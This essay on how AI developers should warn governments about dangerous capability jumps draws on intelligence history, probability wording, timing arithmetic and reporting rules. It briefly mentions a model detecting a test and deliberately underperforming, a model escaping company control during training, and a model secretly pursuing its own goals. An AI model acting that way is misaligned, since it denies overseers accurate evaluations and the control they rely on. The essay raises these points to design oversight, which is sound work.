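Publishing definitions of probability terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries, who took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Participants interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

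Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar online test of the scale that US intelligence analysts use. Among the 924 participants, one group saw the range in brackets within the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second group could click to open a table of definitions, a third could see the range by hovering over the phrase, and a control group got no definitions. On average, 66% of readings matched the official range in the first group and 32% in the control group. Neither the table nor the pop-up helped substantially. If a developer defines its terms in an appendix, it should therefore expect most officials to read the warning as if the terms were undefined.

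### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

One of the opponents Kent called "poets" accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision", and argued that a loose phrase can convey a useful impression when nobody has enough evidence to give odds. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) makes a milder objection, explaining that British analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is.

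Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to bands like those that intelligence services use consistently made them less accurate, which suggests that the finer distinctions were meaningful. The tournament's questions had clear answers, though, and its forecasters got regular practice. A company estimating what a new kind of model can do has less evidence to work from, so its numbers probably deserve less trust.

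Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) also ran experiments on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numbers fear roughly the opposite. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the weaker forecasters.

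The larger risk seems to come from whoever writes the number. To reduce it, a developer can collect staff estimates before staff discuss them and round them to the nearest five or ten points, since "61.5%" implies much more precision than "about 60%".

Kent conceded to the poets that many readers are like them and will take away only a general impression, however carefully the writer chooses the terms. The bracketed format is a reasonable compromise because it gives these readers a word while still including a number for everyone else.

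### The American and British scales

Kent never got his table into the official estimates, and American analysts went on arguing about numbers for decades. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) studied 50 expressions in the key judgements of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which leaves no room for doubt and appeared more than 700 times.

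The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ICD 203 requires analysts to choose one of two sets of seven terms for likelihood. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
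|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| (within "unlikely") | | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
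| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar enough to be confused. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a developer that sends both governments the same word may give them different impressions. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, although the British scale gives it a fixed range.

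The low bands are too wide for some AI decisions. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference in expected loss. In the earlier example, outside testing was worthwhile above 10%, so an official could not decide from the phrase alone whether to order it.

Developers should still use the official terms, because many officials already know them, and add the number. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses the Yardstick to score how likely a cyber or terrorist attack is over two years, and Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's defence ministry, uses it in public updates on the war in Ukraine. Stating the period matters as much as using the scale, because a probability with no end date is hard to interpret.

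Besides setting out vocabulary, ODNI's ICD 203 tells analysts to put the main message first, describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and point out where a judgement has changed since the last report. It also tells them not to avoid a difficult judgement merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. These standards would suit an AI company's warning with hardly any change.

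### Likelihood and confidence

A probability expresses how likely a claim is to be true. Confidence concerns how good the evidence behind that probability is, and how easily new evidence could change it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining doubt and, where they can, how to reduce it.

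Suppose two companies each report a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The first has finished all its tests and expects to learn nothing more for months. The second has one early result and will run another test on Friday, which detects 90% of real cases and has a 10% false-alarm rate. By Friday evening, the second company's estimate will be about 79% if the test is positive or about 5% if it is negative. An official should decide now what to do about the first model, but for the second it is usually better to wait for Friday's result and prepare in the meantime.

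ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of a sentence like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

Likelihood and confidence are still related. A National Intelligence University paper calls them "separate but not separable" and illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade, because near-certainty needs strong evidence.

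When a developer's staff disagree about a model, a warning should give the range of their estimates and explain why they differ. In 2011, advisers gave President Barack Obama estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. They had much the same evidence but disagreed about how far to trust it. The range was useful, but Obama also needed to know what caused it, and he later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

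### Charles Allen's warning about Kuwait

On July 25, 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered near Kuwait, Charles Allen, the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, issued a memo headed "warning of war". SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen* quotes a summary of it by Richard Russell, who has written about the CIA's work on Iraq. Allen judged that Iraq could soon send a force large enough to occupy much of Kuwait, and put the chance of some kind of military operation at better than 60%. Eight days later about 100,000 Iraqi soldiers invaded and quickly took the whole country.

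Allen had used a number, as Kent would have wanted, but it did not persuade the White House. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997) draws on an interview with Allen and the memoirs of several of the officials involved. President George H. W. Bush's advisers thought that Saddam Hussein was bluffing to extract money from Kuwait, and they relied on Arab leaders who told them so. As late as July 31, King Hussein of Jordan, who had correctly warned Israel in 1973, and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt were describing the threats as bluster.

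The theory that Iraq was bluffing rested on the assumption that one Arab state would not invade another. Yet Iraq had threatened Kuwait in 1961, and Britain had taken the threat seriously enough to send troops. Allen argued that the force on the border was much bigger than Iraq would need to seize the disputed oilfield there. He told Mitzel that analysts tend to explain away such breaks in a pattern, often by calling them irrational.

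Allen's reputation may have made his memo easier to dismiss. Colleagues described him as brilliant but contrarian, and in 1973 he had told President Nixon that the Egyptian and Syrian exercises were a bluff. There is no direct evidence that anyone in 1990 discounted the memo for these reasons.

Allen wasn't the only person to doubt the bluff theory. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990), a classified bulletin issued the same day as his memo, said "Iraq probably is not bluffing". It predicted that any first move would be limited, but added that the force would be able to carry out whatever operation Saddam chose. Allen and the CIA's analysts therefore seem to have disagreed less about whether Iraq would act than about how far it would go.

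Allen's 60% did not settle that question, because "a military operation of some sort" includes both a border raid and the conquest of Kuwait. An official could have accepted the figure and still pictured only a raid, and the CIA's analysts thought Kuwait itself would probably not retaliate against one. Separate probabilities for a raid, the seizure of the oilfield and the occupation of most of the country would have been harder to misread. They might not have changed the policy, because the administration had other reasons to keep talking to Saddam. Three days after the memo, Bush wrote to him hoping to settle their differences "in a spirit of friendship and candor", according to The National Interest's *When Deterrence Failed*.

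The failure led Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1995, to recommend an overhaul of the agency's warning work. By 1994 the CIA was changing how it wrote up and distributed intelligence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dumb Intelligence*.

### The parts of a usable warning

A developer could easily repeat Allen's mistake by giving a careful probability that a model has "dangerous cyber capabilities". The number is only as clear as the event it describes. A usable warning should contain:

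1. The decision the official needs to make, and the deadline for it.
2. The ability: what the model did, how often, and with how much human help.
3. The comparison with trend, including which trend and how many months early the result came.
4. The tests, who ran them, and what they could not show.
5. The probability of a specific claim, with a date if it concerns the future.
6. Confidence in that probability, and the reason for it.
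7. Who could have the same ability next, and when.
8. The evidence against the developer's view, including colleagues who disagree.
9. What would change the assessment.

A warning should start with the decision the developer needs from the official, because a busy official may read nothing else. If the developer can't name a decision, it should say that the message is for information only, or the official will waste time looking for the request.

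Companies will probably be most tempted to drop the last two items, since they seem to weaken the case. But an official who later finds the contrary evidence elsewhere will wonder what else the company left out. Stating what would change the assessment also gives government testers something specific to look for. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* similarly tell analysts to identify, where appropriate, the indicators that would alter their uncertainty.

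Such a statement is useless if nobody goes back to it. In 1973, for example, Israeli analysts kept to their assumption even though the arrival of the aircraft in Egypt should have disproved it. The warning should therefore name the person who will watch for the changes and send a correction.

The seventh item is the hardest to fill in because a company knows much less about its rivals than about its own model. The company should give a rough probability and say that its confidence is low, rather than write "soon".

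### A vague warning rewritten

Here is an invented warning of the kind that a cautious communications department might approve:

> Our newest model shows a sudden, large increase in cyber capability. We believe there is a serious possibility that it could enable significant attacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable models may be widely available soon. We would like to discuss next steps with the government.

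Every sentence in it could be true of almost any frontier model, and an official would have nothing to check and nothing to decide. This version, in about 160 words, gives the same official both:

> Please decide by March 12 whether CAISI will test Model X before its planned release on April 2. On March 1, the model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, without human help. Our previous best model failed all 10 attempts with the same tools and computing time. The trend since January 2025 had suggested this result would come in October. The network had no active defenders, and only our own staff have run the test. We think it likely (about 60%) that Model X can take over a small, weakly defended real network, but our confidence is low because the supporting evidence comes from one simulation. However, Model X failed all 10 attempts on a second simulated network, and two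 of our nine reviewers put the chance below 30%. If CAISI cannot repeat our result, we will lower our estimate to about 25%. We also think it likely (about 65%) that another company will have this ability by September.

| Vague wording | What replaced it | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Step change" | 6 of 10 against 0 of 10, seven months ahead of a named trend | An official can check it. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. |
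| "Serious possibility" | "Likely (about 60%)" | The word comes from the US scale, and the number is beside it in the sentence. |
| "Could enable" | "Can take over" | It describes what the model can do, and makes no claim about whether anyone will use it. |
| "Significant attacks on critical infrastructure" | "A small, weakly defended real network" | A test without defenders is no evidence about power stations. |
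| "May be widely available soon" | 65% for another company by September | It tells officials how long they may have, and they can score it afterwards. |
| "Appropriate next steps" | A test before April 2, with a decision by March 12 | It names one decision, and leaves three weeks for the test. |

The rewritten warning drops the claim about infrastructure because a developer that has tested the model only on a small simulated network doesn't know what it would do to a power grid. Some people at the company may feel that this understates the danger, but Allen's case suggests that officials need a clear picture of the event more than a dramatic one.

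The vague version leaves out the limits, the failed second test and the two dissenters. It also leaves out the last sentence, which lets a specialist examine the company's reasoning. A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the company is treating a failed repeat as 4.5 times as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has it. A CAISI tester who thinks CAISI's test is better or worse than this implies can dispute the figure.

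The confidence sentence is separate from the probability, as ODNI requires, and gives the reason for the confidence level. An official who reads that the supporting evidence comes from a single simulation can see why the company is asking for a second one.

The message contains nothing that would help an attacker. It leaves out the flaws the model exploited, the order of its steps and the tools it had, since the official can decide about testing without them. CAISI's testers will need some of these details, which the company can send them separately. A warning about biology should reveal even less. It could report that novices using the model did better than novices using only a search engine on a test graded by specialists, without naming the organism or the stage of the work.

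Officials often forward a single paragraph or copy one sentence into a briefing, and the caveats may get lost. When Kent's office once had to produce tables of speculative figures about another country's nuclear weapons, it printed a caution in red across the tables in case anyone separated them from the text. For the same reason, the developer should put each caveat next to the claim it limits instead of collecting them all at the end.

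Readers can misunderstand even a well-written warning. Kent only found out that his had failed because a reader happened to ask what it meant, and in 1941 Admiral Stark never asked Kimmel what he had done about the war warning. A developer can call the official the same day and ask what probability they took from the message and what they intend to do by March 12.

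## How early must a warning come, and what should be ready when it does?

The official in the rewritten example had until March 12 to decide on a test, because the model was due for release on April 2. Most real warnings have no fixed date. How early they must come depends on how soon someone else will have the same ability and how long governments and defenders take to respond.

### Usable time

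Usable time is the time left for defence after everyone has finished checking and deciding:

usable time = time until others have the ability − (time to verify + time to transmit + time to decide)

Suppose a developer finds a jump, and others will catch up in seven months, or about 30 weeks. The developer takes four weeks to verify the result, government testers take another four, and officials take eight to decide what to do. If the message takes only a day or so, 14 weeks remain for defence. The table shows, in weeks, what happens when one figure changes.

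| Case | Until others have the ability | Developer verifies | Government tests | Officials decide | Left for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 30 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Others catch up in four months | 17 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Officials decide in two weeks | 30 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Cutting the lead time by 43% removes 93% of the usable time, because checking and deciding still take 16 weeks. The developer and the government could save four weeks by testing at the same time.

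Fourteen weeks is not long for the people who have to install the patches. An industrial operator that patches once a quarter would get through one round in that time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% patched it monthly or more often, and those in most sectors patched quarterly or less often. The main obstacles were a shortage of skilled staff and fear of stopping operations.

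### How long until others catch up?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and forecast that they would match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar gap in hacking ability for models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

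The forecast seems to have been about right. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, downloadable since November, with one that Anthropic released in June. They performed comparably on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June, so it was presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, open models were at most 30 to 34 weeks behind the April announcement. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, spent about nine of those weeks waiting for full access.

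If the gap is equally likely to be any length from 17 to 30 weeks (AISI's July range), an operator that needs 13 weeks to patch has only about an 8% chance of finishing in time, because the gap would have to last at least 29 weeks. If officials decided in two weeks instead of eight, the chance would rise to about 54%. Governments can speed up their own decisions more easily than they can slow rivals' progress.

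The answer also depends on who the "others" are. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the same simulated attacks 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI could still monitor its users and block them, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded. If a thief copies the original model, there may be no usable time.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting the best models achieves little because downloadable ones are already extremely useful for several hacking tasks. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But AISI still finds that the best downloadable models are several months behind the best restricted ones, and defenders with early access can use those months to fix flaws.

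### Four points at which to warn

A developer could warn a government before training a model, during training, when its staff first use the model, or shortly before release. The developer knows more at each later stage but can change less.

| Stage | What the developer knows | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, trends, results from earlier models | Whether and when to train, security, which tests to prepare |
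| During training | Scores of saved versions, including partial progress on hard tasks | Whether to continue, training methods, security |
| First internal use | Most test results, and how the model behaves in real work | Who may use it, what it can reach, which defenders get it early |
| Before release | Full results, outside tests, how well the safeguards work | Release date, customers, safeguards |

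Before training, a developer can usually give only a strategic warning, because the model doesn't exist yet. But this is the only stage when nobody can steal or misuse the model. Barnett wants governments to start tracking abilities before models become directly dangerous or can automate AI research, and companies to report how much computing hardware they have as well as their test results.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains why it is risky to wait until a model's release to warn governments. Someone could steal a model that only staff use, staff could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable model might escape the company's control even during training. She would require reports at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power (adjusted for more efficient methods) grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a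 fixed list. Her proposals are for a hypothetical government-run project, but they suit private developers too.

The size of that factor affects how often developers test. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. A jump between rounds would go unnoticed for longest under the sixfold rule, unless another trigger prompted earlier tests.

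Companies have often disclosed much later than this. OpenAI made GPT-4o available on May 14, 2024, but did not publish the document describing its risks and tests until August 8. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the company only "aims" to inform a government, and only once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The framework scored 50% for information sharing because the wording was vague. The timing is a bigger problem, because the government would hear of the danger only after it already existed.

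The best default time for a full warning is probably early in the developer's internal use of a model. AISI measures the gap between models by their release dates, so warning officials before release gives them extra time. If a developer has a model for six weeks before releasing it and warns at the start of that period, the usable time in the basic example rises from 14 weeks to 20. The developer should still give officials a short briefing before a large training run, saying which tests it will use and what result would surprise it.

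### Precursor abilities

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research propose warning about the simpler skills that a dangerous ability depends on. They call these "precursory capabilities" and define them as "but for" skills, without which the final ability is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

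Companies would agree on a chain of such skills for each danger and divide each chain into zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. When an internal test first detects a listed skill, the developer would tell a government testing institute, long before release. Pistillo and Stix think even the two weeks that EU law allows for some notifications is too long.

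A precursor that nearly every model has makes a poor warning. By definition, every model with the dangerous ability has the "but for" skills, which are the ones that ability requires. If 80% of harmless models also have such a skill, finding it in a model multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.25, raising a 5% probability that the model is dangerous to about 6%. If only 10% of harmless models have it, the same 5% rises to about 34%. Early precursors are more useful for reassurance, because a model that lacks a truly necessary skill can't have the dangerous ability.

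According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 22 steps of AISI's 32-step simulated attack in its best run, two months before Mythos Preview finished the attack. If Anthropic or AISI had treated Opus 4.6's result as a precursor and warned officials in February, the government would have had about eight more weeks to prepare. Officials could have used that time to decide what to do if the next model finished the attack, even though they could not have known that it would.

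The proposal's weak point is its assumption that a result is impossible without the listed precursors. A model may reach the same result by a route that nobody listed, just as Egypt crossed the Suez Canal without the air power that Israeli analysts thought it needed. Pistillo and Stix work through only one illustrative chain, for a model that secretly pursues its own goals, and say it isn't complete. A government that received every precursor report from every company could also have more than it can handle. The early reports should go to technical staff, who can follow a trend without repeatedly alarming ministers.

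### Dahl on broad and specific warnings

Early warnings tend to be broad, and Erik Dahl's work on surprise attacks suggests that broad warnings seldom move leaders. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Dahl (2020) found the same three problems before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and before COVID-19: experts' strategic warnings changed little, specific intelligence came too late, and leaders were not willing to listen to intelligence and act on it.

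In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told Congress that the country was vulnerable to a large outbreak of infectious disease. In the same testimony he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. In the interview *Erik Dahl* (Georgetown University Press, 2023), Dahl asks where a decision maker who wanted to act on all these warnings would have started.

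COVID-19 probably began to spread in the United States in late January or early February 2020, at levels too low for surveillance systems to detect. On January 23 an intelligence briefer told President Trump that the virus did not appear very deadly. On February 7 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than a severe flu, but he still did not take decisive action. Dahl doesn't blame Trump alone, because many other governments were slow too.

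Dahl's 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack a place it called "AF", which they thought was Midway. They had the base there broadcast a false report that its water plant had failed, then intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, sent his carriers to ambush the Japanese fleet. The intelligence was specific, a simple test had confirmed it, and Nimitz trusted the codebreakers.

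Even specific evidence isn't always enough to prompt an adequate response. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the American warning in person, but The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response didn't match the warning's urgency.

If leaders respond mainly to specific evidence, they will often respond late. In the basic example, if the result that convinces them arrives ten weeks after the first suspicious one, only four of the 14 weeks for defence remain. If officials have already agreed what they would do and need only one week to confirm it, 11 weeks remain.

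A developer that has only a broad warning should therefore ask for a decision about preparation. For example, it could ask, "If our next model takes over a defended network, which agency will warn the water companies, and what will it tell them to do?" This is more useful than saying "AI hacking is becoming dangerous" because it gives an official something specific to decide, and the official can answer without first accepting that the danger is near.

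### Acting before anyone is sure

Thomas Schelling, in a passage quoted by SKMurphy, wrote that surprise happens partly because people hold back until they are certain the moment has come, which is "usually too late". In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". She advised governments to stop planning for certainty and prepare a wider and more finely divided range of responses, so that they could match their actions to how much they knew.

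In October 1962 the United States had options between ignoring the Soviet missiles in Cuba and bombing them. It flew more reconnaissance missions and imposed a naval blockade, which it could tighten or lift.

Officials had few such intermediate steps ready for AI in 2026. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls the dispute over Anthropic's models a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. Hersman studies national security at the research organisation GovAI and once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. If the only tool officials have ready is a strong one, as with export controls in June, they may well use it when a milder one would do.

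Several developers have tied their safeguards to thresholds, and governments could do the same with their responses. The scheme below illustrates this for hacking in the United States and lists who would be responsible for each response.

| Evidence | Response | Owner | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late precursor appears | Repeat the test with more computing time, then run an unpublished one | The developer's head of evaluations | Neither test finds the skill |
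| The developer's tests find the full ability | Government testers examine the model | The director of CAISI | They report a result |
| Government testers confirm the ability | Defenders get early access, and operators clear their patching backlog | The director of CISA | Operators have fixed the most serious flaws |
| Others will probably have the ability within weeks | Delay general release and start emergency patching | The national cyber director | A fixed date, unless the director renews it in writing |
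| Someone has stolen the model or begun an attack | Isolate exposed systems and help the victims | A White House official named in advance | Investigators have contained the attack |

The owner and a deputy should each have the authority to start the response without calling a meeting. The last column matters because officials will hesitate to start a response they can't easily stop.

Minutes matter only in the final row. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed could be vital if a model is stolen, but it would save almost no time in the basic example, where officials spend eight weeks deciding.

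### Capability-based planning

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should worry less about which AI disaster is most likely and more about what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. "Capability" here means something a government can do. Pandemic influenza, for example, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

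Their method has three steps:

1. Build a varied set of scenarios. The researchers use four kinds of danger: hacking, biological attack, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm.
2. Rate each government capability against each scenario. Does it apply? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The raters also score how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.
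3. Choose a rule, such as "helps in many futures and rarely backfires", and see which capabilities satisfy it most often.

The researchers tried the method on 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Coordination, within a government and between countries, ranked near the top under almost every scoring rule. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, which gave coordination within government 0.04 out of 1. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others, its chance of having all 12 ready would be 28%.

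These results are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability. Their first recommendation is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis before it happens. This would take so little effort that the case for it hardly depends on the results.

The paper sets no triggers for action, because people can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that disagreement can block any response. Barnett adds that researchers can't yet reliably translate benchmark scores into levels of risk, so clear red lines are hard to draw.

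A fixed trigger can also be wrong or gamed. Copple describes Israel's assumption about Egypt in 1973 as an informal checklist. Following it, Israeli intelligence watched airfields while Egypt used its yearly exercises to disguise preparations for crossing the Suez Canal.

AI companies could game a trigger even more easily. IAPS reports that raising a model's computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) improved performance on AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59%. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test with the smaller budget. A model that detected the test might also deliberately underperform.

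Those are reasons to design triggers carefully, but without any triggers, officials would have to argue about every warning from the beginning. The rules should fix the computing budget, include some unpublished tests, and require a review every few months regardless of the scores. When a model reaches a trigger, the response should start unless the trigger's owner explains in writing why it shouldn't. The owner should also be free to act before then. Governments also have to keep the system running. Canada had built a network to detect outbreaks early, but Dahl writes that it appears to have been inactive in the months before COVID-19.

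### Hacking and biology

Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix the flaws an attacker would find, so even a few weeks of early access is valuable. But publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. An operator that patches quarterly is exposed for most of the quarter. Some older industrial systems no longer get patches, so their owners need time to isolate or replace them.

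Biological defences usually take much longer. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval about 47 weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. The Cipher Brief's *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* traces part of the success to a US military research programme from 2008. At the same speed, a new vaccine would arrive 33 weeks after the 14 weeks of usable time ran out. Vaccine developers also need to know which pathogen to target, and a warning that a model can help people make biological weapons doesn't identify one.

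Companies and governments also have fewer chances to learn from biological misuse than from cyberattacks, which they see constantly and have ways to share information about. Hersman writes that biological misuse is rare and that industry and government have no established channel for sharing information about it. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon. She expects a period in which companies are anxious about their models and officials lack the context to judge them.

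However, harm may come well after others get the model, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Mengesha and colleagues also judged that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to a biological attack than to a loss of control over AI, presumably because countries already have hospitals and public health agencies. But nobody knows how long the practical obstacles will delay an attacker, and AI may shorten that delay.

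A developer should therefore warn about biology earlier than about hacking, while the model has only some of the necessary skills. It should ask for measures that work against many pathogens, such as stocks of protective equipment, better ventilation and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Most of these would be worth having even if the model turned out to be harmless.

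## Who should receive a warning, and by what route?

As of December 2026, a US company that discovers a dangerous jump in a model's capabilities could call half a dozen government offices, but no law designates any of them to receive such a warning. Most legal duties begin only when a model is released or after harm occurs, and the routes for warning the government before then are voluntary.

### Federal routes in the United States

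The main federal route comes from Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

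This sequence of access fixes one problem from the Mythos episode, in which some companies may have had the model before senior officials heard about it. But the order covers only hacking, so it gives a company no route for warning the government if its model suddenly becomes good at biology. The threshold is also classified, so a developer may have to ask the NSA whether its own model has crossed it.

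The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers could decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also created a "clearinghouse" for software flaws, not for reports about what models can do. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

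Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework emerged from a White House meeting with leading AI companies that week and that the government did not publish it.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a separate route through agreements its parent agency made with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Testers who receive a model this way may still have to discover for themselves what is unusual about it.

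On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks it, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the others. None of these layers requires a company to tell the government anything. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

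### State, European and British rules

The most detailed American law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act covers nearly the same kinds of incident as California's law but sets a much shorter reporting deadline (Wikipedia, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that repeat violations carry higher penalties.

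The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including deadlines for incident reports. In Britain, AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to demand a model or a report.

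| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model that may pass the hacking threshold | The federal government | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
| CAISI's agreements | A major new model | CAISI | Before and after public release | None |
| White House Accord | Training or deploying a frontier model | The company's own board committee | First compliance review planned by January 31, 2027 | None |
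| SB 53, incidents | Serious harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
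| RAISE Act | Nearly the same incidents as SB 53 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, notification | High-impact capabilities | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | As above |
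| AISI's testing | A company volunteers a model | AISI | None | None |

### The missing duty

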